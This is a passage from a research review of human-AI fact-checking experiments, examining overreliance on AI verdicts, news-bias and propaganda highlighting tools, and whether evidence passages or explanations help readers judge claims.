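The wording of the questions probably exaggerated the benefits. The researchers measured usefulness by asking whether "the explainability features presented" helped people assess the story, and understanding by asking whether the explanations were comprehensible. People in the rating-only group had to answer these questions about explanations they had not seen, which may account for some of the difference between versions.

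The higher trust is harder to dismiss, but it may not be a good thing. People who saw highlights or free text trusted the assistant more, even though it gave the same ratings in every version and was wrong about the same two stories.

### The two mislabelled stories

To measure how far people followed the assistant, Schmitt and colleagues calculated how much of the distance between a person's first rating and the assistant's rating the person then covered:

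AI preference = (second rating − first rating) / (assistant's rating − first rating)

They limited the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose a reader first rates a story 80% true, sees that the assistant rates it 20% true, and changes their rating to 50%. The reader has moved 30 of the 60 points toward the assistant's rating, so their score is 0.5.

Both groups had significantly lower scores on the mislabelled stories than on every other type. The differences were 0.65 to 1.05 standard deviations among crowd workers and 0.92 to 1.26 among journalists. On average, participants evidently did not follow the assistant blindly. The researchers say journalists also followed the wrong ratings much less than crowd workers did, but they report no significance test of that difference.

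The score may overstate how discriminating people were, because it depends on how far their first rating was from the assistant's. A reader who moves 15 points towards a rating of 20% scores 0.25 if they started at 80% and 0.75 if they started at 40%. The mislabelled stories were clear-cut, so many people probably started far from the assistant's rating and would have got low scores even if they moved as far as they did on other stories. The score is also 1 for anyone whose two ratings both equal the assistant's, although the assistant has not changed their mind.

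Accuracy is easier to interpret, and it fell in both groups on the stories the assistant had mislabelled. Some journalists and crowd workers who had judged these stories correctly on their own switched to a wrong answer after seeing the assistant's. They relied too much on the assistant, even though the researchers had chosen these stories because its errors should be easy to spot.

Schmitt and colleagues blame the free text for overreliance and blind trust, especially among crowd workers. This is plausible, since a persuasive explanation can make a wrong verdict more convincing, but their analysis of the mislabelled stories provides no evidence for it because it does not separate the three versions. Accuracy could have fallen just as much among people who saw only the rating.

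Two wrong ratings are also a weak basis for any conclusion about overreliance. One story tested whether people would reject a true report and the other whether they would believe a false one, and readers might make one of these mistakes much more readily than the other. With only one story for each, any difference could be due to the stories' subjects or wording. Recruiting more people wouldn't fix this, because they would all be judging the same two stories. The 27 journalists made only 54 judgements of these stories, or about 20 in each of the larger groups. Warren, Sun and colleagues also tested free-text explanations on non-experts, in *Show me the evidence* (2026), and systematically varied whether the AI's advice was correct.

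### Why journalists did better

The journalists were 15 points more accurate than the crowd workers before either group saw the assistant. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that media literacy explains part of this gap and can protect people from overreliance. They measured media literacy by asking people to rate their own skills, such as identifying misinformation in the news.

The answers don't support the idea very well. The researchers write that journalists had significantly higher media literacy, but in their table journalists average 5.67 out of 7 and crowd workers 5.73. Without help, crowd workers who rated their media literacy highly were no more accurate than those who did not. Journalists with higher scores lost less accuracy on difficult and mislabelled stories, but the 27 journalists were split into three literacy levels, some of which had very few people.

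The journalists may have benefited from professional habits that a self-rating doesn't fully measure. They may also have been more likely to have read the fact-checks of these stories that Snopes and PolitiFact had already published. And because they were recruited through partner organisations, they may have taken more care than people doing a paid online task. The experiment shows that this group of journalists was better at judging these eight stories, but it doesn't show why.

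### The same experiment a year later

Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) returned to the experiment in *Beyond Transparency* and reached a more cautious conclusion than the 2024 paper, which had reported that free text brought lay people close to expert performance. They write that explanations made the dashboard seem clearer and more useful but did not consistently improve accuracy, and could lead to overconfidence.

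The change can't be due to new data, because both papers describe 600 recruits and 167 exclusions, and several of their test results are identical. The 2025 paper reports 406 participants "including crowdworkers and journalists", but gives demographics for 433 people. In the 2024 paper, the identical results come from tests on crowd workers alone, so the 406 must be the crowd workers, and adding the 27 journalists gives 433. The main text of the 2024 paper lists 134, 140 and 132 crowd workers in the three groups, while the 2025 paper lists 133, 140 and 133.

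A third publication, *Evaluating Human-Centered AI Explanations* (2024), describes the software behind the dashboard and reports results from the same 433 people. Counting the three papers as separate studies would make the evidence look about three times as large as it is.

The later paper adds a chart comparing accuracy between the versions. Both crowd workers and journalists had their highest median accuracy with free text, but their scores also varied more. The authors suggest that free text leaves more room for individual interpretation. They report no significance test for the medians or the spread, and with eight stories a single answer changes a person's score by 12.5 percentage points, so ten journalists could easily show such a pattern by chance. The cautious conclusion fits the evidence better than the earlier one, although the authors also state in the 2025 paper that explanations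 contributed to higher performance.

Participants also answered questions about how they judge news and what else they wanted from the dashboard. About 69% of the answers on judging news mentioned the source's reputation or credibility, and about 16% mentioned checking the facts. Emotional tone, which the cyan highlights marked, was among the less common criteria.

Highlights did reduce requests for an explanation of how the assistant reached its rating. Of those who saw only the rating, 20.3% asked for an explanation, compared with 10.0% of those who saw highlights and 8.3% of those who saw free text. But the highlights did not come from the assistant, and they marked claims and emotional wording, not the reasons for its rating. Some participants may not have asked for an explanation because the coloured text looked like one.

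People most often requested more information about the source, including a link to the original article. They also asked for the references behind a story's claims, or for a second article to compare it with. Highlights can't provide any of these because they only mark words already in the story.

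## Highlighted propaganda and biased wording: what readers retain when the highlights are gone

Most of the experiments so far tested people while the highlights were on screen. People also read news without highlights, so it matters whether using them makes people better at judging unmarked text. Lessons beforehand had helped people a little with unmarked hotel reviews. Two research groups have since tested whether highlighting manipulative or slanted wording in news has a lasting effect.

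### A browser extension that marks propaganda

Zavolokina, Sprenkamp and colleagues (2024), in *Think Fast, Think Slow, Think Critical*, introduced ClarifAI, a tool that uses large language models to find and explain propaganda in news articles. The explanations are meant to nudge readers from what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes as fast, automatic thinking into slow, deliberate thinking. In an online experiment, the researchers found that the tool encouraged people to read more critically.

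Four of the tool's five designers then joined a follow-up study to find out whether the effect would last after people stopped using the tool. For *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*, Hoferer, Jones and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that uses GPT-4o to check text the reader selects for 14 propaganda techniques, such as loaded language, name-calling and appeals to fear. The extension highlights the passages it finds and can explain why each one might be propaganda. It can also search Google and summarise the factual background, with links to sources.

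The researchers hoped the extension would work like a vaccine. According to inoculation theory, people who meet a weakened form of manipulation become more resistant to stronger forms later. Here the highlights and explanations were supposed to do the weakening. Five groups received different "doses":

| What the group received | People in first survey | People a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 82 |
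| Definitions and examples of the 14 techniques | 103 | 86 |
| Highlights and explanations | 102 | 81 |
| Highlights and factual background | 101 | 87 |
| Highlights, explanations and background | 100 | 88 |

The three groups with the extension read one article with it and a second article without it. The other two groups read only the second article. A week later, everyone read a third article without help.

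### More careful reading, but only with the tool

Hoferer and colleagues measured critical thinking with six questions about how the reading felt. On seven-point scales, participants rated, for example, whether it was more like a "quick skim" or a "slow, careful read", and whether their thinking felt automatic or effortful.

While using the extension, all three groups scored significantly higher than the control group, which didn't have it. The published test results imply differences of about 0.3 standard deviations for the two groups with partial versions and 0.5 for the group with the full version. When these groups read the second article without it, their scores fell significantly, and no group differed significantly from any other.

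The first of these comparisons is weak because the people with the extension were reading the first article and the control group was reading the second. The first article may have required more thought. That difference could also explain why scores fell when the extension was gone. A group that read the first article without the extension would have shown whether the article or the extension was responsible. The comparison on the second article is fairer, since everyone read the same text. But people who had used the extension were on their second article and may have been getting tired, which could have hidden a small benefit.

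The questions also measured how people read rather than how well they understood the article. Using the extension means selecting passages, reading explanations and comparing them with the article, which is slow and deliberate even if the reader reaches the wrong conclusion. The higher scores may therefore just describe what using the tool is like. Hoferer and colleagues acknowledge that the tool made people interact more with the article and that this could have affected the results.

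A week later, 424 of the 506 participants returned. The groups again scored about the same, except that the group that had seen highlights and factual background scored higher than the control group (p = 0.033). Five groups allow ten such comparisons, so one result like this could easily be due to chance. That group's scores had also changed since the first survey (p = 0.015), but the researchers classed the change as not significant. If they had applied an equally strict standard to the first comparison, only the full version of the extension would have shown a significant benefit.

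### Feeling more aware of propaganda

Participants who had used the extension felt it had made them more aware of propaganda techniques. But when the researchers showed participants passages from the articles and asked whether each contained propaganda, no group did significantly better than the others.

The test counted passages as propaganda if the tool itself had flagged them, so it measured agreement with GPT-4o, whose flags may not be reliable. NYU's *Large Language Models fall short in detecting propaganda* describes a test in which GPT-4o's predecessor, GPT-4, did worse than a smaller, specially trained model. However, using GPT-4o's flags as the standard should have favoured the people who had used the extension, because they had seen examples of those flags. They still did no better, so it is less likely that the test missed a real improvement.

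Without the tool, people who had used it did about as well as people who had never had it. Hoferer and colleagues suggest that users treated it as a "crutch" and didn't learn to think critically on their own. But their data don't show dependence, which should have made former users do worse than the other group. A simpler explanation is that one session with the extension taught people little that these tests could detect.

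### Six ways to show biased wording

*Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter, 2026) used a harder test, in which readers had to find the biased words themselves. Biased words here are those that signal a viewpoint or stir emotion, such as "curdling" used to describe an economy.

The 214 US participants first read a short explanation of biased wording with examples. They then read nine statements of 40 to 70 words from news articles about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, and rated each for bias, emotion and trustworthiness. Six groups each saw a different indicator with the statements, and a control group saw none. The researchers then gave everyone six new statements about abortion, without indicators, and asked them to click on every biased word.

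Three researchers experienced in labelling media bias chose the words to highlight, so the experiment shows what people can learn from expert highlights, not from a model's. The same three also decided the right answers for the test.

| Indicator shown earlier | People | Mean F1 without it | Mean d′ without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights on biased words | 30 | 0.510 | 1.276 |
| Gauge: share of biased words, labelled low, medium or high | 33 | 0.526 | 1.203 |
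| Trust score of up to six shields | 28 | 0.488 | 1.168 |
| Mix of positive, negative and neutral emotion | 33 | 0.474 | 1.077 |
| News outlet's political position | 28 | 0.446 | 1.001 |
| Bar: share of biased words, without labels | 31 | 0.430 | 0.941 |
| None | 31 | 0.427 | 0.957 |

People who had seen highlights found 37% of the words that experts considered biased, compared with 25% in the control group. Their precision was also slightly higher (82% compared with 77%), so they were not just clicking more words indiscriminately. After adjustment for politics, age and other differences, highlights raised d′ by 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.46) and F1 by about 0.06. Unlike Hoferer and colleagues, the researchers found a benefit that remained after the highlights were gone, although these readers still missed nearly two-thirds of the biased words.

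The evidence for this benefit is not strong. The groups were small, and the researchers compared six indicators with the control group, which made a significant result more likely to occur by chance. The p-values for highlights, 0.019 for d′ and 0.040 for F1, would not be significant after a strict correction for six comparisons. But highlights had also done best in earlier research on media bias, so the result was not surprising.

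The adjustment is also questionable because it accounted for how biased each participant thought the test statements were, and seeing highlights earlier could have changed those opinions. If so, the adjustment may have removed part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Without adjustment, the difference in d′ was 0.32.

### What the highlights may have taught

Readers may have learned how these experts mark text. In one statement, all three experts marked the phrase "Team Blue made a risky bet". A reader who clicks only on "risky" has noticed the slant but found only one of the six marked words. Someone who has seen nine statements with whole phrases highlighted may learn to click on whole phrases too. That would raise recall and d′ without making the reader any better at noticing bias.

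The experts often disagreed about which words were biased. All three marked 119 words, and only two marked another 97, which they settled by discussion. Their agreement was 0.47, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Readers who learn to match the experts' choices are therefore partly learning their taste.

The gauge improved F1 by 0.067, about as much as highlights did, but its effect on d′ was not significant. Hinterreiter suggests that the gauge taught people how much to mark without making them better at telling biased words from neutral ones.

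The gauge group found 38% of the biased words with a precision of 76%, close to the control group's 77%. Under the usual assumptions behind d′, if the control group had lowered its standards until it found that many, its precision would have fallen to about 70%, whether a tenth or three-tenths of the words are biased. The gauge group's higher precision suggests some improvement in discernment as well as a greater willingness to click.

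The difference between the adjusted gains in d′, 0.25 for highlights and 0.14 for the gauge, is also inconclusive because it is about as large as the uncertainty in either figure. The experiment was too small to show that highlights taught discernment while the gauge did not.

The plain bar showed the same percentages as the gauge but had no effect on the test. While it was on screen, it led people to rate the statements as less biased than the control group did. A statement counted as highly biased if more than 30% of its words were biased, but a bar only a third full looks like a low score. The gauge avoided this problem by labelling the same percentage "high bias".

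### Larger tests, including labels from a model

Two larger experiments support the idea that people can learn from highlights. In *Enhancing media literacy*, Spinde, Wu and colleagues showed 23 sentences from news articles to 470 people from the United States and Britain. One group saw yellow highlights on sentences that experts considered biased, a second saw highlights chosen by a trained language model, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated 23 new sentences without highlights.

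On the new sentences, people who had seen the experts' highlights did significantly better than the control group, by 0.25 standard deviations. People who had seen the model's highlights did better by 0.21 standard deviations, which was not quite significant (p = 0.077). The two groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that the experts' highlights taught people more than the model's.

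This is encouraging for automatic highlighters, because the model made many mistakes. The paper reports that it missed five biased sentences and wrongly flagged eight unbiased ones among the 23 teaching sentences, but these counts fit the paper's accuracy figures only if they cover all 46 sentences in the experiment. In that case, the model was wrong about 28% of the sentences. Perhaps people can pick up a general idea of biased wording from examples even when some are wrong.

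The control group, which practiced without highlights, improved too, by 0.21 standard deviations from the first set of sentences to the second, although the second set may have been easier. Some of a highlighter's benefit might therefore come from simply asking readers to look for bias.

In the second experiment, 846 people read four articles with different combinations of highlights, then marked biased text in an article without highlights about the launch of the James Webb Space Telescope. Highlighting biased phrases in the earlier articles had the clearest benefit. Highlighting whole sentences also helped, but only when the phrases were not highlighted. Labels showing whether a phrase was typical of the political left or right made people slightly worse at the later test.

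Spinde and colleagues scored whole sentences in this test, so a reader who clicked on one word in a biased sentence got full credit. Learning to mark longer phrases therefore can't explain the improvement. However, both experiments used F1, which can rise when readers simply call more sentences biased. If half of the sentences are biased, someone who calls every sentence biased has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Of these experiments, only Hinterreiter's used d′, which avoids this problem.

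### Political agreement

People find it harder to notice slanted wording when they agree with it. In Hinterreiter's experiment, liberals were worse at finding biased words in liberal statements. Conservatives were similarly worse with conservative statements, but only on d′, a measure of how well people distinguish biased words from unbiased ones. The researchers describe political agreement as the strongest predictor of reduced detection, often stronger than the indicators.

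The paper's largest figure is the effect of agreement on liberals' F1, −0.14, which is more than twice the gain from highlights. But it compares liberals with moderates, who did better on statements close to their own position. Adding back the moderates' gain of 0.066 leaves liberals about 0.07 worse on liberal statements than on others, which is still enough to cancel the benefit of highlights. On d′, the same calculation gives a loss of about 0.1 for both liberals and conservatives, less than half of the 0.25 gained from highlights.

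Liberals also rated liberal statements as more biased overall, even though they found fewer of the biased words in them. The researchers suggest that liberals sensed the slant but couldn't locate it, because familiar phrases from their own side sounded natural. The study had too few conservatives to draw firm conclusions about them.

The analysis doesn't show whether highlights reduce the effect of politics, because it did not test whether any indicator worked differently on statements that people agreed with. An earlier experiment tested this, but with the highlights still on screen. In *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?*, Spinde, Jeggle and colleagues (2022) gave 985 people in the United States a slanted article about abortion or gun laws. Some of them saw the biased wording highlighted, with a short explanation that appeared when they moved the cursor over a highlight.

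Highlights made people rate the articles as more biased, but political agreement had a much larger effect on the ratings. People were more lenient towards articles from their own side, and highlights did not significantly change this. Highlights also did not change people's opinions about abortion or gun laws. Because every article was slanted, the higher ratings could reflect either better judgement or more suspicion.

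A highlighter may therefore help people most with news they already distrust. The telescope article didn't have this problem because it was uncontroversial, so the improvement that Spinde and colleagues found on it might be smaller for political news.

### Why the results differ

Hinterreiter and colleagues and Spinde and colleagues both found a benefit once the highlights were gone, but Hoferer and colleagues did not. The week's delay in Hoferer and colleagues' study can't explain the difference, because they found no benefit even on the article that people read straight after using the extension. The other two studies tested people only in the same session, so they don't show whether what people learned would last a week.

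A change of topic doesn't explain it either. Hinterreiter's participants switched topics from Twitter to abortion, and those in Spinde and colleagues' second experiment ended with an article about a telescope, yet both did better than the control groups.

The outcome measures are a more likely reason. A reader could get better at spotting loaded words without feeling that they were reading more slowly or with more effort, so the critical-thinking questions might miss the improvement. The propaganda test came closer to measuring skill, but people answered only yes or no for each passage. Hinterreiter's test recorded which words people marked in six statements, so it could detect smaller changes. It also closely matched the highlighting, since people saw marked words and then marked words themselves.

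The amount of practice also differed. Hinterreiter's participants learned one idea, biased wording, and judged nine statements with highlights. People with the browser extension had a single article to learn up to 14 techniques, some of them subtle. An article may contain only one or two examples of a technique, and the next article may contain none. Hoferer and colleagues suggest repeated sessions, exercises, and highlights that gradually disappear as readers improve.

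Hoferer and colleagues' study, which found no benefit, had about 100 people per group, compared with about 30 in Hinterreiter's. Even 100 is too few to detect a small effect reliably. If the extension had improved people's unaided scores by 0.25 standard deviations, as the experts' highlights did for Spinde and colleagues, a comparison of two groups of 100 would have shown a significant difference only about 42% of the time. Hoferer and colleagues' results therefore make a large lasting benefit unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one.

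Hinterreiter's estimate may be too high, because with 30 people per group an effect usually has to look large to be statistically significant. The confidence interval for the gain in d′ starts at 0.05, which would make almost no practical difference. A small benefit immediately after practice would be consistent with all of these studies.

### Loaded wording and false claims

Getting much better at spotting biased words would not necessarily help people detect misinformation. The sentence "The curdling economy shrank by 2% last year" may be true despite its loaded word, and it may still be false if "curdling" is removed. Hinterreiter's participants had to find words like "curdling" and did not have to judge whether the statements were true.

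Learning to spot loaded wording might help readers only a little in detecting false stories. Suppose that half of 100 stories are false, and that 60% of the false stories and 40% of the true ones contain loaded wording. A reader who spots loaded wording perfectly and treats it as a sign of falsehood will judge 60 stories correctly. That is better than guessing, but the reader will still believe 20 false stories and reject 20 true ones.

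Readers may also confuse biased wording with emotion. In Hinterreiter's experiment, people's ratings of how emotional a statement was correlated strongly (0.71) with their ratings of how biased it was. A reader trained to look for bias could therefore doubt true reports that are emotional but not biased.

Spotting loaded language can still help people notice when a writer is trying to steer them, which is worth knowing even if every fact in the story is correct. But readers need the official figures to find out whether the economy really shrank by 2%.

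## Showing evidence passages instead of a verdict

An evidence passage is text from an outside source that bears on whether a claim is true, such as official statistics on the economy. A tool can show readers the passage and let them judge the claim, or it can also give a verdict and explain it. Researchers at Google DeepMind compared these options in unusual detail.

### What the assistant could show

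In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers to decide whether individual sentences were accurate. Google's chatbot had written the sentences for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had already judged every sentence, and their majority answer counted as correct. All workers could search the web, including those without an assistant.

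The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts in steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out useful quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers could show or hide the output of each step.

| Part | What the worker saw |
|---|---|
| Search results | The assistant's search queries, with links and short extracts from the pages they found |
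| Selected evidence | A numbered list of the most relevant quotations, copied word for word, with links |
| Reasoning | The separate claims in the sentence, and an explanation of whether the evidence supported each one |
| Verdict | "Accurate" or "inaccurate" |
| Confidence | Low, medium or high, with a percentage |

Eight groups saw different combinations of these parts, and every group that saw the selected evidence also saw the search results. A ninth group saw two outputs, an argument that the sentence was accurate and an argument that it was inaccurate. A tenth group had no assistant. Each group had about 72 people, and everyone with an assistant read warnings that it could be misleading.

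The researchers measured the assistant's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence. If 60% of the usable runs ended in "accurate", the verdict was "accurate" with 60% confidence. The main results cover the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower.

| Shown to workers | Accuracy overall | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
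| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The best form of help was search results with selected evidence, and no reasoning, verdict or confidence. It raised accuracy by 8 points when the assistant's hidden verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 2.5 points higher than without help, a difference that was not significant. (One chart caption gives the unaided average as 69.3%, but the two unaided figures in the table work out at about 67%.)

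Adding the reasoning and verdict helped people more when the assistant was right, but it made them significantly worse when the assistant was wrong. Jain and colleagues show the size of that loss only in a chart. The 45% in the table is calculated from the row's other two figures and the assistant's accuracy. It implies a loss of about 16 points.

Search results alone made no significant difference, whether the assistant was right or wrong, and workers may have ignored them. The useful step was apparently picking out a few quotations from the results.

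The assistant can also find good evidence and still give the wrong verdict. If it misread the right quotation, for example, a reader who saw only that quotation could still reach the right answer. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted sentences by the final verdict and did not check whether the evidence itself was misleading.

The overall benefit of evidence (p = 0.023) is less certain than the harm from reasoning with a verdict (p < 0.001). The researchers compared nine forms of help with no help, and the benefit of evidence would not be significant after a strict correction for that many comparisons. Evidence was also not significantly better than most of the other forms.

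### Only the sentences the assistant was unsure about

Jain and colleagues limited the analysis to uncertain sentences because they gave people only those and let the assistant decide the rest. The assistant was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual workers. But on the 280 uncertain sentences, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided workers was right 71.3% of the time.

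This choice favours evidence over verdicts because people judged these sentences better than the assistant did. Its verdicts were therefore poor advice, and nearly two in five of its explanations supported the wrong answer.

In the table, people are 6.7 percentage points more accurate with reasoning and a verdict than with evidence alone when the assistant is right, and about 19 points less accurate when it is wrong. If these figures stayed the same as the assistant improved, the two forms of help would give equal accuracy when the assistant was right about 74% of the time (19 / (6.7 + 19) ≈ 0.74). The assistant was right on about 92% of the sentences where it was confident. Jain and colleagues found that some other forms of help worked better than evidence when the assistant was more confident.

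Dividing the labour raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3% when unaided people judged the 280 sentences by majority vote, and to 91.3% when people had evidence. But the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

Practice may also explain much of the increase from 89.3% to 91.3%. The people shown evidence did the task later than the unaided group, and many had already taken part in earlier rounds. When the researchers tested experienced workers again, the combined system scored 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with people shown evidence.

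That later round seriously challenges the main result. It had about 471 people per group instead of 72, and unaided workers now scored 74.1% on the uncertain sentences. Showing evidence did not significantly improve accuracy, and showing the full output, including the verdict and confidence, reduced it to 70.0%. In another test, which paid a bonus for accurate work, workers scored 68.9% unaided and 72.4% with evidence, a difference that was also not significant. The bonus did not stop people from following wrong verdicts.

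Evidence passages may therefore mainly help people who are new to checking facts or not trying very hard. Ordinary readers are often both, so the passages would still be useful to many of them.

### Passages against explanations

An earlier paper, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), compared the two kinds of help on claims that people had written to be difficult. The experiment used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Eighty crowd workers, 16 per group, each judged 20 claims based on Wikipedia, half of them true.

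One group saw only the claims. Another also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program rated most relevant, nearly 1,900 words in all. A third saw a short explanation, including a verdict, that GPT-3.5 had written from the same paragraphs. Accuracy was 59% with the claims alone, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. People took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.53 minutes with the passages.

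The averages were similar, but accuracy with an explanation depended heavily on whether the explanation was right. When it gave the right answer, people who read it were 87% accurate, compared with 79% for people who read the passages and 61% for people with no help. When it gave the wrong answer, accuracy was 35% with the explanation, 54% with the passages and 49% with no help. People often said they had followed a wrong explanation because it sounded convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or because they knew nothing about the topic.

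The groups were very small, and GPT-3.5 was wrong about only 22% of the claims, so each group judged wrong explanations about 70 times. But a larger experiment with a newer model suggests the same conclusion. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed 162 people answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers made 30% of the answers wrong but plausible. Participants checked each answer against the full article, the three paragraphs that shared the most words with the answer, or a language model's explanation.

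The last two rows of the table are calculated from the overall accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted. Because 30% of the answers were wrong, those two figures determine how many right answers people accepted and how many wrong ones they caught.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
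| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people with explanations caught significantly fewer wrong answers, about half as many as people with passages. They also trusted the system that produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.3 for people with passages, although everyone saw answers of the same quality.

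Explanations seem to have increased people's willingness to accept an answer more than they changed their ability to judge it. These averages give a d′ (a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones) of about 2.0 with the full article, 1.9 with passages and 1.8 with explanations. Passages had a weaker effect in the opposite direction, leading people to reject some right answers. This happened mainly with answers that summarised several parts of an article, perhaps because three paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm them.

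The explanations in Irons and colleagues' study were probably more misleading than those a real checking tool would give. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify every answer. Even so, it sometimes objected to a wrong answer, and it would presumably have done so more often if it had been asked to check the answers.

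The two experiments also tested different benefits of passages. Si and colleagues compared passages with no help, and the passages raised accuracy by 14 points. Irons and colleagues compared passages with the complete article, which already contained every answer, so the passages could save time but not add facts.

### Arguing both sides

If a one-sided explanation misleads people, a tool could instead present the case for and against a claim. Si and colleagues tested this with another group of 16. Seeing both sides raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims where it was right. Neither the 56% nor the 73% differed significantly from the score with passages.

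People had trouble choosing a side because GPT-3.5 could invent support for the wrong one. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. GPT-3.5 correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but when arguing for it, only repeated that he was third and attributed this to Wikipedia.

In the DeepMind experiment, the group that saw two opposing outputs scored 64.9%, the lowest of the ten groups, though not significantly below the unaided group. Verdicts neither misled these workers when wrong nor helped them when right. They had about twice as much text to read as any other group, and the researchers had not trained the assistant to argue for a chosen side.

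A more interactive version did better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after talking to AI advisers that cited sources. In 448 sessions, two advisers argued opposite sides over three rounds, and the person could question them. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In another 448 sessions, each with a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

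The chance to ask questions may explain why debate worked here but not at DeepMind. But the comparison put the single adviser at a disadvantage, because the researchers had the adviser argue for the wrong answer about half the time. In their detailed results, people with a single adviser ended up about 84% accurate when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If those rates held, people would be more accurate with a single adviser than with a debate whenever the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time.

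### Explanations with the evidence beside them

A tool can also show an explanation with the passages behind it, so that readers can check the explanation against them. Experiments have had mixed results with this approach. Si and colleagues found that people given both were 87% accurate when the explanation was right, as high as with the explanation alone. When the explanation was wrong, they were 43% accurate, compared with 35% for the explanation alone and 54% for the passages alone, but the 43% was not significantly different from either. People given both also took 2.7 minutes per claim, which lost the explanation's main advantage, speed.

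Warren and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking sites, each with an AI verdict and how certain the AI was, as a percentage. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got no explanation. Everyone could click to open two evidence documents.

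People chose to use the verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. The type of explanation did not significantly affect either figure. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when evidence is available, and suggest that explanations which quote specific evidence make errors easier to spot. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

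Every group saw the evidence, so the experiment can't show that the evidence was responsible. It also compared explanations against a verdict and certainty score, while Si and colleagues compared them against passages without a verdict. People without an explanation already used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts, so the verdict alone may have caused much of the harm. In the DeepMind experiment, a verdict and confidence score alone made people significantly less accurate when the assistant was wrong.

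The data are also compatible with explanations doing modest harm. People who read an explanation of the verdict followed 39.5% of the wrong verdicts, 4 points more than people who read none. With about 70 people per group and four wrong verdicts each, the margin of error on that difference is at least 8 points either way. Si and colleagues saw an 11-point loss when they added an explanation to passages, which is close to the edge of that range.

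The answer choices may also have reduced overreliance. Participants were asked whether to use the AI's verdict or "do more research", not whether the claim was true, so anyone with doubts had a safe option. The researchers adopted this question because people in early trials often just read the evidence and ignored the AI.

Putting the documents on the same screen did get people to read them. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on an AI system's links to outside sources. In this study, 64% opened both documents for every claim. Among people who got no explanation, 83% did so, compared with 55% to 57% of those who got one, so explanations partly replaced reading the evidence.

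Participants also wanted to know the sources of the evidence, which the researchers had hidden to avoid bias. Some tried to guess the source from the style of the text, and some treated statistics as a sign that it was trustworthy. A false passage full of numbers might mislead these readers as easily as a bad explanation would.

### How persuasive a wrong explanation is

Giving reasons for a wrong verdict makes it more convincing. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). They could then change their ratings after seeing AI feedback, which was sometimes wrong. Some people received only a label, such as "This is false", and others also received reasons written by GPT-3, an older model.

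Wrong labels raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Wrong explanations increased the first effect by another 0.32 points and the second by 0.72, making each over 40% larger. The analysis seems to compare wrong feedback with correct feedback, so the harm compared with no feedback would be smaller.

Danry and colleagues also report that wrong explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. They had not planned this comparison. One possible reason is that many people had already rated the headlines roughly correctly, which left honest explanations less room to change their ratings.

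Wrong explanations also influenced people who might be expected to resist them. People who scored well on a test of resisting quick, intuitive answers were no less affected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a wrong explanation of why it was true.

Readers were somewhat protected when an explanation's logic was bad. An explanation is logically invalid if it could be true while the verdict is false, as in "this report about the mayor's resignation is true because the city has a mayor". Invalid explanations produced ratings 0.35 points lower than valid ones for false headlines, but the difference was not significant for true headlines. Readers can notice a missing logical step without the outside information they would need to notice an invented fact.

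Participants had no passages to check, and the researchers had selected the explanations for relevance and quality. The results therefore show how readers can be affected by a wrong explanation that sounds good when they have only that explanation. The free-text explanations in the news dashboard put readers in much the same position.

### Whom readers trust to check wording and evidence

Readers also have opinions about which kinds of checking a machine is suited to. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, showed 291 US adults social media posts that either an AI system or human fact-checkers had supposedly flagged as false. The flag came with a reference to contradicting evidence, a note about suspicious wording, or no explanation.

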